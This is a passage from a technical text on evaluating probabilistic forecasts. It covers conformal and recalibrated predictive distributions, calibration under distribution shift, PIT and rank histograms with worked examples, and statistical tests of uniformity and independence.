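A split-conformal forecast based on residuals has the same shape and width every day and only shifts with the point forecast. If stormy days are harder to predict than settled ones, its intervals will be too narrow on stormy days and too wide on settled ones. Dividing each residual by an estimate of that day's uncertainty lets the width change, though the shape stays the same.

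The method of Vovk and colleagues from 2019 removes this restriction by starting from a complete predictive distribution F for each case, which need not be calibrated. The forecaster computes the PIT values pᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ) of the calibration cases and issues

Q(y) = [#{pᵢ < F(y)} + τ·(1 + #{pᵢ = F(y)})]/(n + 1).

Apart from the small effect of τ, this replaces each stated probability with the share of calibration PIT values below it. If only 80% of the past outcomes fell below the stated 90% quantiles, the new forecast gives a probability of about 0.8 where the original gave 0.9. Beran's correction H(G(y)) works similarly, but it takes the PIT values from simulations of the fitted model, so the model's errors carry over. Here the PIT values come from real outcomes, and the rank proof still applies with pᵢ in place of the residuals.

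Vovk and colleagues illustrate the repair with a forecaster who knows the true conditional distribution A for every case but issues φ(A), where φ(u) = u². If the temperature follows N(20, 2²), he issues the distribution of the warmer of two independent draws from it. His stated median is 21.1 degrees, and 71% of outcomes fall below it.

His PIT values are squares of uniform numbers, so in a large calibration set the share of them below v is close to √v. Applying this square root to his forecast gives √(A²) = A, the true distribution. Even with a small calibration set, he gets exactly the result he would have gotten by starting from A, because squaring preserves the order of the PIT values. The same is true of any other strictly increasing φ.

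The recalibrated distribution function still has sampling error. At the true median, its standard deviation is about 0.5/√n with n calibration cases, which is 0.05 for 100 cases and 0.016 for 1,000. Recalibrating distributions that were already perfect would therefore make them slightly worse.

Recalibration fully corrects the forecasts only because the distortion is the same in every case. If forecasts are too warm in summer and too cold in winter, recalibrating with all the PIT values pooled corrects them on average but leaves an error in each season.

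In a small experiment on artificial data, Vovk and colleagues recalibrated a kernel method, which forecasts from a weighted average of similar past cases. Recalibrating it on 1,000 separate cases improved its average score on 1,000 test cases for a wide range of settings.

### When the data are not exchangeable

If the new case differs systematically from the calibration cases, its residual is no longer equally likely to have any rank, and the proof fails. For example, if a thermometer drifts upwards after calibration, the new residuals will tend to rank near the top and the PIT values will cluster near 1.

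A simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) changes only the distribution of the predictor x. The outcome has the distribution N(0, (1 + x)²), so its spread grows with x, and each prediction interval is symmetric about 0 with a width based on 500 calibration cases. When x was uniform on [0, 1] in both calibration and testing, the 90% interval had a half-width of 2.51 and covered 90.0% of outcomes. When the test cases instead had mostly small x, the same interval covered 94.6%, and a half-width of 2.13 would have been enough for 90% coverage. The opposite change is more dangerous because, under the same model, an interval of half-width 2.13 covers only about 84% of outcomes when x is uniform.

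The u² example shows that the IID assumption is not always necessary. By Lévy's theorem, the true conditional distributions give independent and uniform PIT values for any sequence of continuous outcomes, even if the weather differs between July and November. Applying the same distortion to every forecast keeps the PIT values independent and identically distributed, which is all the repair requires. But a forecaster who does not know that her distortion is fixed has no guarantee that the repair will work.

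*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) restores the guarantee when the change in distribution is known. The method weights each of the n + 1 cases by the probability that it is the new one, given the cases but not their order. Under exchangeability, every weight is 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the weights differ, and the forecaster adds them up instead of counting cases.

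In the nine-residual example, suppose that −4, −3, 5 and 6 come from windy days, that windy days have become twice as common relative to calm ones since calibration, and that tomorrow will be windy. Tomorrow and the four windy days each have weight 2, and the five calm days each have weight 1, for a total of 15. The residuals below 2.5 have a combined weight of 8, so the value at 22.5 lies between 8/15 and 10/15, or 0.53 and 0.67, instead of between 0.6 and 0.7. The band is wider because tomorrow's share of the total weight has risen from 1/10 to 2/15.

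In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights, so Jonkers and Ziegel let each weight vary between a lower and an upper limit and take the widest resulting band. If every weight in the example could be 20% too high or too low, the band at 22.5 would run from 0.43 to 0.75. If the limits contain all the true weights with probability 95%, the band contains a calibrated distribution with at least that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the forecaster knows how conditions have changed.

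### Stronger guarantees

A uniform PIT can hide errors that depend on the forecast or on x. One response is to look for methods that are valid in small samples and also converge to the true conditional distribution. Vovk proved in 2017 that some conformal methods do both for every data distribution P. But the convergence can be slow, and a forecaster with 200 cases cannot tell how close the forecasts are to the true conditional distribution.

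Calibration is hard to guarantee from a finite sample, even for point forecasts. A point forecast is expectation-calibrated if it equals the average outcome among the cases that receive it, so even a forecaster who always gives the same prediction would have to know the exact mean of the outcomes. In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) therefore construct intervals that contain a calibrated prediction with a stated probability.

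Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, take a similar approach to whole distributions. They start from methods that are calibrated on their own training data. For example, suppose a forecaster groups past days with similar weather maps into bins and uses the distribution of outcomes in each bin as the forecast for its days. The outcome of a day picked at random from a bin then follows that bin's forecast exactly, so the method is auto-calibrated in sample.

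To forecast a new day, the forecaster adds that day to the data with a candidate outcome, refits the method and records the resulting distribution. She repeats this for every possible outcome and issues the band between the lowest and highest values of these distributions. One of the candidates is the real outcome. Because the days are exchangeable, the new day with its real outcome is equivalent to a random pick from the n + 1 days, so the distribution fitted with that outcome is auto-calibrated for it. The band therefore contains an auto-calibrated distribution.

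The forecaster cannot tell which distribution in the band is calibrated, because that depends on the outcome she is trying to forecast. If the band is thin, any distribution inside it is close to calibrated. The thickness is usually 1/(m + 1) for a bin with m past days, so smaller bins, which make the forecasts more specific, also make the guarantee less precise. She can also use the outer edges of the band as the limits of a prediction interval, which then has at least its nominal coverage.

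Allen and colleagues prove that binning is the only way to be auto-calibrated in sample. They also apply their theorem to isotonic distributional regression (IDR), which fits distributions that shift towards higher outcomes as a predictor increases. Even if the real relationship is not increasing, IDR satisfies a condition that is slightly weaker than auto-calibration but still implies calibration in probability. The IDR band is thinner where there are more past cases. Allen and colleagues' upper bound on its average thickness, 14n^(−1/6), falls below 1 only when n exceeds 7.5 million, so it shows that the band eventually shrinks but is uninformative for ordinary samples.

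They compared both methods with the Least Squares Prediction Machine on three data sets.

| Data | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes whose spread increases with x | 2,000 training and 5,000 test cases, 10 bins | Overall coverage correct for all three; the machine's intervals covered too often at low x and too rarely at high x |
| Length of stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units | 77,312 test cases, the most recent quarter of the data | Same pattern, with the regression forecast of the stay in place of x |
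| Daily mean temperature at 35 central European stations | Forecasts 24 hours ahead, two years of test data | All three performed very similarly |

In the hospital data, the IDR band was usually thin, but in 54 cases its thickness was 1, so at some outcomes the band allowed any probability from 0 to 1. Binning and IDR also had better interval scores than the machine, where the score penalises both width and misses. Conformalised quantile regression, which adjusts estimated quantiles so that overall coverage is correct, did almost as well, though it lacks the conditional guarantee. At the temperature stations, the spread of the outcomes hardly depended on the forecast, so the stronger methods had little to correct.

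*Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (Allen, Pescara and Ziegel, 2025) uses the same theorem for a different purpose. The method adds the training residuals to a new point forecast, a common practice that gives a predictive distribution calibrated in probability in sample. With split data, it is identical to the split-conformal procedure based on residuals. Without splitting, it gives valid distribution functions for any regression method, so the forecaster no longer has to check that Q increases. The method still guarantees only calibration in probability.

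The drawback is that the band can become very thick. In ordinary least squares, an extreme candidate outcome can move the fitted line without limit, so a modified version refits the model after removing the cases with the largest residuals. Simulations of this version covered two settings, one linear and one curved with changing variance, with 100 training cases and 1,000 repetitions in each. In the linear setting, coverage was close to nominal for levels from 50% to 95%, and the intervals were about as wide as those of the corresponding conformal methods. In the curved setting, a flexible kernel regression gave thicker bands and intervals that covered more often than their nominal level, whereas the conformal bands had a thickness of 1/101 throughout.

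## Computing PIT values and reading their histogram

Each method in the previous section guarantees calibration only under an assumption, such as exchangeable cases. An analyst who does not want to rely on that assumption can compare the forecasts with outcomes, usually with a histogram of the PIT values. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix each forecast before its outcome is known.
2. Compute one PIT value, F(y), for each case.
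3. If F jumps at the outcome, use the randomised PIT, which draws a point from the jump.
4. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and count the values in each.
5. Plot the counts with a line at the expected count and limits for sampling variation.

If a forecaster issues only quantiles at evenly spaced levels, the analyst can count the outcomes between successive quantiles instead of computing PIT values, as in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026).

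### Fixing the forecasts first

A model fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data. Suppose an analyst estimates the plug-in forecast N(x̄, s²) from five temperatures and checks it on those same temperatures. The squared errors divided by s² always average 0.8, because s² uses the divisor 4 and the average uses the divisor 5. With the correct mean and variance they would average 1 in the long run, so the forecast looks slightly too wide. For new temperatures the expected value is 2.4, so the forecast is actually much too narrow.

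When the cases have no natural time order, the analyst can forecast each case from all the others. *A hierarchical spatio-temporal model to analyze relative risk variations of COVID-19* (2020) does this to check a model of daily case numbers in Spain, Italy and Germany. If refitting is impractical, the analyst can simulate data sets to see what the histogram of a correct model looks like after estimation. *Count-Model Validation and Vector NSI Inference with Public CONUS+ Reactor Spectra* (2026), which deals with counts from a reactor experiment, recommends simulation for this reason.

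### Two hundred values in ten bins

Suppose 200 independent PIT values fall into ten bins as follows.

| Bin | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 34 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 22 | 33 |

If the forecasts are calibrated, each count is binomial with mean 200 × 0.1 = 20 and standard deviation √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. About 95% of counts in any one bin should then lie between 12 and 28. Only the two end bins fall outside these limits.

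With ten bins, however, more than a third of histograms from calibrated forecasters would have at least one count outside such limits. Limits of 8 to 32 contain all ten counts at least 95% of the time for a calibrated forecaster. The counts in the end bins exceed these limits too.

The chi-squared statistic combines all the bins. It adds up the squared differences from the expected count and divides by that count:

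(14² + 2² + 3² + 6² + 7² + 7² + 5² + 3² + 2² + 13²)/20 = 550/20 = 27.5.

The ten counts must sum to 200, so the statistic has 9 degrees of freedom. A calibrated forecaster would get a value this large with probability about 0.001.

The statistic ignores the order of the bins and would also be 27.5 if the two tallest bars were in the middle, so the analyst has to look at the histogram's shape to find the error. Here exactly 100 of the 200 outcomes fall below the forecast median, which gives no sign of bias. But the central 80% interval, the middle eight bins, contains only 133 outcomes, or 66.5%, so the forecasts are too narrow. Normal forecasts with three quarters of the correct standard deviation would give expected counts of about 34, 19, 17, 16 and 15 from either end to the middle, close to those observed.

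### How many bins

Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bins generally adequate, but small samples need fewer. Heinrich (2020, *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*) had more than 15 statisticians judge by eye whether histograms came from uniform data, and collected 432 verdicts. Four in five of these verdicts matched a rule that rejects the histogram if the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of cases exceeds 0.1. In the example, this ratio is 27.5/200 ≈ 0.14.

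For a calibrated forecaster, the ratio averages (k − 1)/n with k bins and n cases. With ten bins, this average is 0.045 for 200 cases but 0.18 for 50, so most people would reject a typical ten-bin histogram of 50 calibrated forecasts. For 100 cases, Heinrich calculates a false rejection rate of about 5% with five bins and about a third with nine. He advises against using only two bins, however small the sample, because two bins cannot show whether the forecasts are too wide or too narrow.

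A cumulative plot avoids the choice of bins by showing, for each u between 0 and 1, the share of PIT values at or below u. The curve should lie close to the diagonal. In the example, the U-shaped histogram corresponds to a curve that is 0.08 above the diagonal at u = 0.2, meets it at 0.5 and is 0.075 below it at 0.8.

Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, show how much the choice of bins can matter with an example of 250 values that stay within the 95% limits for individual bins when plotted in 20 bins but exceed them in 50. They propose a cumulative plot with a band that contains the whole curve of a calibrated forecaster 95% of the time. To find the band, they simulate many sets of uniform values and record the smallest binomial tail probability along each set's curve. The 5th percentile of these minimums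 sets the limits at every point. For large samples, where the band is very narrow, they recommend plotting the difference between the curve and the diagonal.

### The shapes and their causes

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the main shapes with outcomes drawn from N(0, 1) and several wrong forecasts. The table gives the expected share of PIT values in some bins of a ten-bin histogram.

| Forecast | Error | Lowest bin | Two middle bins | Highest bin | Shape |
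|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | none | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| N(0, 0.75²) | too narrow | 17% | 15% | 17% | U |
| N(0, 2²) | too wide | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | hump |
| N(0.5, 1) | too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | slopes down |

When forecasts are too high, outcomes land low in the predictive distributions, so the tall bars of the PIT histogram are on the left. The tall bars are on the right when forecasts are too low.

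*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) found that the ensembles from dynamical climate models were too wide, while those from AI models were too narrow. For the AI models, the departure from uniformity was significant only for surface temperature in monthly values, but for all three variables studied in annual values.

A forecast can also combine errors. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's last example is a skewed forecast that gives no probability to outcomes below −2 and too much to very high ones. About 25% of the PIT values fall in the lowest bin, the middle bars form a hump, and the top two bins are almost empty.

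Spikes confined to the end bins usually mean the forecasts give too little probability to extreme outcomes. Any outcome outside the range of a bounded forecast has a PIT of exactly 0 or 1, so it falls in an end bin. Forecasts that are too narrow throughout also raise the neighbouring bins, as in the 200-case example.

In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, Hamill (2001) warns against uncritically reading a U shape as a lack of spread, because it can have other causes. For example, when temperatures follow N(20, 2²), the earlier forecaster who tosses a coin between N(21, 2²) and N(19, 2²) states the correct standard deviation, but his opposite biases put 12.7% of the PIT values in each end bin and only 17.7% in the two middle bins combined.

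Measurement error has a similar effect, and Hamill says analysts should account for it. If a forecast of N(m, 2²) is right for the true temperature but the thermometer has independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, each end bin receives 12.6% of the values. Widening the forecast to N(m, 2² + 1²) before comparing it with the readings corrects for this.

### Errors that cancel between groups

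Suppose the 200 cases in the example were winter days, and that 200 summer days gave the opposite pattern.

| | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 34 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 22 | 33 |
| Summer | 6 | 18 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 18 | 7 |
| All days | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

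The histogram for all days is flat, although the forecasts are too narrow in winter and too wide in summer. The chi-squared statistic is 27.5 in each season and 0 overall. Someone who needs reliable winter intervals should therefore draw a separate histogram for winter.

In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) simulated forecasts that alternated between stretches of being too narrow and stretches of being too wide. The pooled histogram was close to flat, so a single correction estimated from all past PIT values changed little. A correction that adapted to recent PIT values improved the average log density at the outcome by a further 0.07 to 0.09 per period.

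Like Dawid's test sets, the groups should depend only on information available before the outcome. Each group has fewer cases than the full set, so its histogram needs fewer bins. With many groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance.

Grouping needs further care when the forecast is an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* (Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz, 2012) studies the effect of grouping when the simulated outcomes are random draws. If an ensemble has a single member, and the member and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the outcome is below the member half the time overall. On days when the member is above its median, the outcome is below it three quarters of the time. Grouping by the ensemble's own values can therefore make a correct ensemble look biased, while grouping by season would not.

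### Rank histograms for ensembles

For an ensemble with m members, meteorologists usually plot a histogram of the outcome's rank among the members, from 1 if it is below all of them to m + 1 if it is above them all. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every rank is equally likely, so the rank histogram is flat apart from sampling variation. Other shapes have the same meanings as in a PIT histogram.

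Uniform ranks do not make the ensemble's empirical distribution function calibrated in probability. This function gives each member a probability of 1/m. If i members lie below the outcome, its value there is i/m. The possible values are 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and each has probability 1/(m + 1). As Resin and colleagues show, this gives, for i from 1 to m − 1,

P(F(Y) < i/m) = i/(m + 1) < i/m < (i + 1)/(m + 1) = P(F(Y) ≤ i/m).

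A uniform variable would have probability exactly i/m on both sides. Randomising the PIT does not help, because the jumps are at the members and a continuous outcome practically never coincides with one.

The error arises because the empirical distribution function gives no probability to values outside the ensemble's range, but the outcome falls there with probability 2/(m + 1). With ten members, the stated 90% quantile is the ninth smallest member, and the outcome falls at or below it with probability 9/11, or 82%. With 50 members, this probability is 45/51, or 88%.

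The histogram of these values can also be misleading. Ten members give eleven possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the analyst sorts them into ten equal bins, the last bin contains both 0.9 and 1. Even with uniform ranks, that bin would hold about 36 of 200 outcomes, and every other bin about 18.

Heinrich avoids this by turning each rank r into

(r − 1 + U)/(m + 1),

where U is a new uniform random number for each case. If the ranks are uniform, these values are uniform on [0, 1], and the analyst can sort them into any number of bins. This also makes it possible to compare ensembles of different sizes with the same bins. Heinrich describes the result as identical to the randomised PIT histogram of the empirical distribution function, but for continuous outcomes the two differ, for the reason just given. The formula instead gives the PIT of the Dempster–Hill distribution, which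 includes the regions beyond the extreme members.

### Histograms for counts

The randomised PIT depends on random draws, so in 2009 Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a histogram for count data that uses no random numbers. It divides each case among the bins in proportion to how much of the predictive CDF's jump at the observed outcome lies in each bin, instead of drawing one point from the jump.

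The earlier forecast of emergency calls was a Poisson distribution with mean 2. At an outcome of two calls, its predictive distribution function jumps from 0.406 to 0.677. With ten bins, the analyst spreads the case evenly over that interval, adding 0.35 of it to the fifth bin, 0.37 to the sixth and 0.28 to the seventh. This is equivalent to giving each case a distribution function that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 across its jump. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) averages these functions over all cases to get F̄, and gives bin h of H the height F̄(h/H) − F̄((h − 1)/H).

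The result is the average of all the randomised histograms that the same data could produce. It has the same expected shape but less random variation, so the binomial limits and the chi-squared distribution used above no longer apply exactly. Paul and Meyer's *pit* function for R draws this histogram. Because of an old bug, its default option "relative" plots densities, with the flat line at 1, and turning the option off plots relative frequencies.

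Yang's double PIT, published in 2024, keeps the ordinary value F(Y) but compares it with the distribution implied by the forecasts, because F(Y) is not uniform for a correct count forecast. Let H(u) be the probability that F(Y) ≤ u when Y follows the forecast, averaged over all the forecasts. Suppose half the forecasts are Poisson with mean 2 and half are Poisson with mean 3. The largest values of F that do not exceed 0.5 are 0.406 and 0.423, so H(0.5) is their average, 0.415. If the forecasts are right, about 41.5% of the F(Y) values should be at or below 0.5. When the forecasts vary enough for F(Y) to be continuously distributed, the analyst can check whether the values are uniform after applying H to each one, and the method is called "double" because this is a second transform after F.

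Yang designed the method for counts, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting extended it in 2026 to all real-valued outcomes. Their double PIT condition requires the actual distribution of F(Y) to equal H. It is equivalent to calibration in probability for continuous forecasts and to auto-calibration for yes-or-no outcomes. For other discrete outcomes, neither the double PIT condition nor calibration in probability implies the other.

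The earlier example with dry, showery and wet days shows that forecasts can have a uniform randomised PIT and still fail the double PIT condition. The errors in the two wrong forecasts cancel in the randomised PIT, but F(Y) equals 0.75 on 18.75% of days instead of the 12.5% that the forecasts imply.

An example from Resin and colleagues, adapted here to the same three kinds of weather, shows the other. The forecaster issues three forecasts, each a third of the time.

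| | Dry | Showery | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Actual frequencies after it | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Second forecast | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Actual frequencies after it | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Third forecast | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Actual frequencies after it | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

F(Y) takes each of its possible values exactly as often as the forecasts imply, even though the first and third forecasts are badly wrong. The randomised PIT reveals the errors because its density alternates between 2/3 and 4/3 over the four quarters of the range. An analyst with count data can therefore benefit from checking both F(Y) and the randomised PIT.

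### Two assessments of wind forecasts

Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods in the Stateline wind speed study, which covered May to November 2003. The persistence method adds each of the 19 most recent errors to the latest observation. The autoregressive method fits a normal time-series model to the site's own measurements. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from nearby towers and distinguishes between weather regimes.

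| | Persistence | Autoregressive | Regime-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT histogram | looks flat | humped | looks flat |
| Coverage of the central 50% interval | 50.9% | 55.6% | 51.2% |
| Coverage of the central 90% interval | 89.2% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Average width of the 90% interval (m/s) | 7.51 | 6.55 | 5.31 |
| Average CRPS (m/s) | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.97 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared difference between the forecast distribution function and a step function that rises from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all wind speeds. It penalises both miscalibration and width, so lower values are better.

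The histogram for the autoregressive forecasts shows too many outcomes near the middle, although these forecasts would look the best calibrated if only the 90% intervals were checked. A standard deviation too large by a constant factor cannot explain both coverage figures, because a factor that gave the 50% interval 55.6% coverage would give the 90% interval about 94% if the errors were normal. The forecasts seem to be too wide in steady conditions and too narrow in changeable ones. Gneiting and colleagues also point out that the model does not account for rapid changes in predictability, and that allowing for them improves the forecasts.

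The persistence forecasts are in effect ensembles with 19 members. The 5% and 95% quantiles of their empirical distribution are the smallest and largest members. If the 19 values and the outcome were exchangeable, the interval between those two members would have coverage of exactly 18/20, or 90%. An ensemble of this size has correct coverage at every multiple of 5%, but not at levels in between.

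The regime-switching forecasts had the narrowest intervals and the best CRPS, and they beat the autoregressive forecasts in each of the seven months. Their 90% intervals covered 88.4% of the observations. That would be almost four standard errors too low if the 5,136 cases were independent, but forecasts for neighbouring hours are dependent.

A much larger recent assessment, by Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, shows what a coarse histogram can miss. They used isotonic distributional regression (IDR) to convert three-day-ahead wind speed forecasts from an AI weather model into predictive distributions. They fitted IDR separately at each point of a 64 × 32 global grid, using data from 2018–2019 and 2021–2022, and tested the forecasts at 732 times in 2020, which gave about 1.5 million PIT values.

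The histogram looks nearly uniform with 17 bins, but with 100 bins the same values show pronounced spikes near 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4, as well as near 0 and 1. IDR groups past cases into blocks and uses the share of a block's outcomes at or below each threshold as the forecast probability, so a block of six cases can give only multiples of 1/6. Any block with an even number of cases can give 1/2, so it occurs more often than 1/5, which requires a block size divisible by five. Biegert and colleagues show that a fraction with denominator q, in lowest terms, should occur with frequency roughly proportional to 1/q.

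Smoothing the distributions largely removed the spikes but introduced other departures from uniformity, which were visible even with 17 bins. The average CRPS hardly changed, going from 0.4397 to 0.4395.

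## Testing uniformity and independence

A PIT histogram doesn't depend on the order of the cases, so it can show whether the PIT values are uniform but not whether they are independent. Neither property implies the other. If a forecaster issues N(20, 2²) every day and temperatures are independent draws from N(22, 2²), the PIT values are independent but not uniform. In the earlier autoregressive example, the colleague who ignored yesterday's temperature had PIT values that were uniform but not independent.

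For one-step-ahead forecasts, Dawid's criterion requires both uniformity and independence, as do many econometricians. Wu and Griffin note that Mitchell and Wallis call the combination "complete calibration". Calibration in probability requires only uniformity, but anyone testing for it still has to consider dependence, because the standard tests of uniformity assume independent values when computing p-values.

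### Tests for a fixed sample

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between u and the share of PIT values at or below u. For n independent values, the 5% critical value is about 1.36/√n. In the 200 winter cases of the previous section, the largest gap is about 0.08, below the critical value of 0.096. The p-value is about 0.15, whereas the chi-squared test on the same data gave 0.001.

The test misses the error because the forecasts were too narrow, so too many PIT values fall at both ends. The surplus at the low end lifts the cumulative curve above the diagonal, but the shortage in the middle brings it back down before the surplus at the high end adds to the gap. Bias moves the whole curve in one direction, so the test detects it much more easily.

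Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, object that a rejection by such a test doesn't show the forecaster what went wrong. They prefer a histogram combined with correlograms, which plot the correlation between values k steps apart against k. They draw one correlogram for the deviations of the PIT values from their average, and one each for the squares, cubes and fourth powers of these deviations. Correlation in the deviations themselves suggests that the forecasts miss changes in the mean. Correlation in the squares suggests that they miss changes in the variance, in the cubes changes in skewness, and in the fourth powers changes in kurtosis.

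They tried this on 8,000 simulated financial returns, in which each day's variance depended on the previous day's variance and squared return. They used the first 4,000 days for estimation and the rest for evaluation. Forecasting N(0, 1) every day gave a histogram with a bump in the middle and raised ends. Forecasting the overall distribution of the first 4,000 days gave an almost perfect histogram, but the squares were still strongly correlated because turbulent days, when the PIT values lie near 0 or 1, tend to follow each other. A bank that relied on these forecasts would hold too little capital in turbulent periods.

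Berkowitz proposed a single formal test in 2001. The analyst first converts each PIT value uₜ into zₜ = Φ⁻¹(uₜ). For a normal forecast, zₜ is simply the forecast error divided by the stated standard deviation. If the PIT values are independent and uniform, the z values are independent and standard normal. The analyst then fits the model

zₜ = μ + ρzₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with εₜ distributed as N(0, σ²),

and compares its likelihood L with the likelihood under μ = 0, σ = 1 and ρ = 0:

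LR = 2·[ln L(μ̂, σ̂, ρ̂) − ln L(0, 1, 0)].

If the forecasts are valid, this statistic has a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in large samples, so the 5% critical value is 7.81. The z values for the colleague who ignored yesterday's temperature have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next. This makes the statistic grow by about 0.29 a day on average, so 50 days are usually enough to reject his forecasts, even though their histogram is flat.

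Berkowitz's test examines only the mean, the variance and the correlation between neighbouring values. Suppose a forecaster issues N(0, 1) every day and the outcomes are independent draws from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The z values then have the right mean and variance and no autocorrelation, so a larger sample does not make the test more likely to detect the error. Yet 1.9% of outcomes fall below the stated 1% quantile. *Financial density forecasts* (2018) therefore adds a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of the z values and a Jarque–Bera test, which checks their skewness and kurtosis. Berkowitz's test would also miss the clustered volatility in the simulated returns, because it appears as correlation between the squared values.

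Wu and Griffin run several tests because each is sensitive to different errors. These include the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared tests of uniformity, the Ljung–Box test of independence, which combines the autocorrelations at lags one to four, and Berkowitz's test of both properties. Running more tests raises the risk of a false rejection. Four tests at the 5% level, for example, can reject valid forecasts up to 20% of the time, but running each at 1.25% keeps the overall level at or below 5%. *Multivariate Specification Tests Based on a Dynamic Rosenblatt Transform* (2018) instead tests both properties at once using pairs of PIT values, which should be uniform on the unit square. The colleague's successive values both exceed 1/2 in a third of cases instead of the expected quarter.

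No list of such checks covers every form of dependence. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, constructs a series in which every outcome has the distribution N(0, 1) but yesterday's outcome largely determines today's. The rule multiplies a function of yesterday's outcome by a large number and keeps only the fractional part, so nearly identical outcomes on two days can be followed by unrelated outcomes. Ordinary PIT tests would accept N(0, 1) as the daily forecast, although someone who knew the rule could issue correct forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.1 or less, depending on how much noise the series contains.

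### Forecasts several steps ahead

When a forecaster issues a new forecast before the previous outcome is known, even ideal forecasts have dependent PIT values. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, gives the example of an inflation forecast made in January for July and another made in February for August. If July inflation is much higher than expected, August inflation probably will be too, because both forecasts were made before the events of the spring.

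The effect on p-values can be large. Suppose a monthly quantity changes by an independent N(0, 1) step each month, and the forecaster issues the correct distribution for 12 months ahead, N(xₜ, 12). Two forecast errors k months apart share 12 − k steps, so their correlation is 1 − k/12. These correlations give the average of n values of z a variance of about 12/n, compared with 1/n for independent values. An analyst who assumes independence when testing at the 5% level whether the average is zero will reject these ideal forecasts 57% of the time. In the earlier example of two-day temperature forecasts, where only neighbouring errors are correlated, the rate is 14%.

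Knüppel reviews three corrections and proposes another. The table also includes the simplest remedy, which is to discard the overlapping forecasts.

| Correction for forecasts h steps ahead | Method | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning | Test only every h-th PIT value | Ten years of 12-month forecasts leave ten values |
| Corradi and Swanson | Kolmogorov-type test with critical values from resampled blocks of data | Needs new critical values for every sample, so analysts hardly use it |
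| Bai and Ng | Test the skewness and kurtosis of z, allowing for dependence | Ignores the mean and variance |
| Adapted Berkowitz test | Leave ρ free and test only the mean and variance | Assumes a form of dependence that ideal forecasts do not normally have |
| Knüppel | Test several raw moments, allowing for dependence | Exact only in large samples |

The adapted Berkowitz test is popular because it is simple, but its critical values are wrong even with unlimited data. This is because the correlation in its model fades gradually without reaching zero, while the correlation for ideal forecasts is zero once they are at least h steps apart.

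Raw moments are the averages of a variable and its powers, without first subtracting an estimated mean or dividing by an estimated standard deviation. Knüppel's preferred version applies them to the standardised PIT, s = √12·(u − 1/2). If u is uniform, the averages of s, s², s³ and s⁴ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Let d be the vector of the four differences from these values. The test statistic is

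n·d′Ω⁻¹d,

where Ω is an estimate of the long-run covariance matrix, which includes the covariances between values from neighbouring periods. In large samples, calibrated forecasts give this statistic a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Raw moments also reveal errors that skewness and kurtosis do not. If the outcomes are normal and the forecasts are normal with the wrong variance, the kurtosis of z is still correct, but its fourth raw moment is not. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) uses the same kind of correction for dependence in tests of forecasts for several quantities at once.

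### Parameters estimated from data

The tests so far treat each forecast as fixed before its outcome. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to a sample and then tests it on the same sample, the z values have mean 0 and a variance of almost exactly 1 by construction, so the forecasts can't fail two of the three parts of Berkowitz's test. The largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also shrinks, so the correct 5% critical value in large samples is about 0.89/√n instead of 1.36/√n. An analyst who uses the usual value will hardly ever reject.

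Testing on new data creates the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster estimates the mean from R past cases, knows the standard deviation, and uses the same estimate for n new cases. The same estimation error enters every z, so the average of z has variance 1/n + 1/R instead of 1/n. If R equals n, a nominal 5% test of this average rejects 17% of the time, even though the model is right. If the estimation sample is ten times as large as the test sample, the rate is only 6%.

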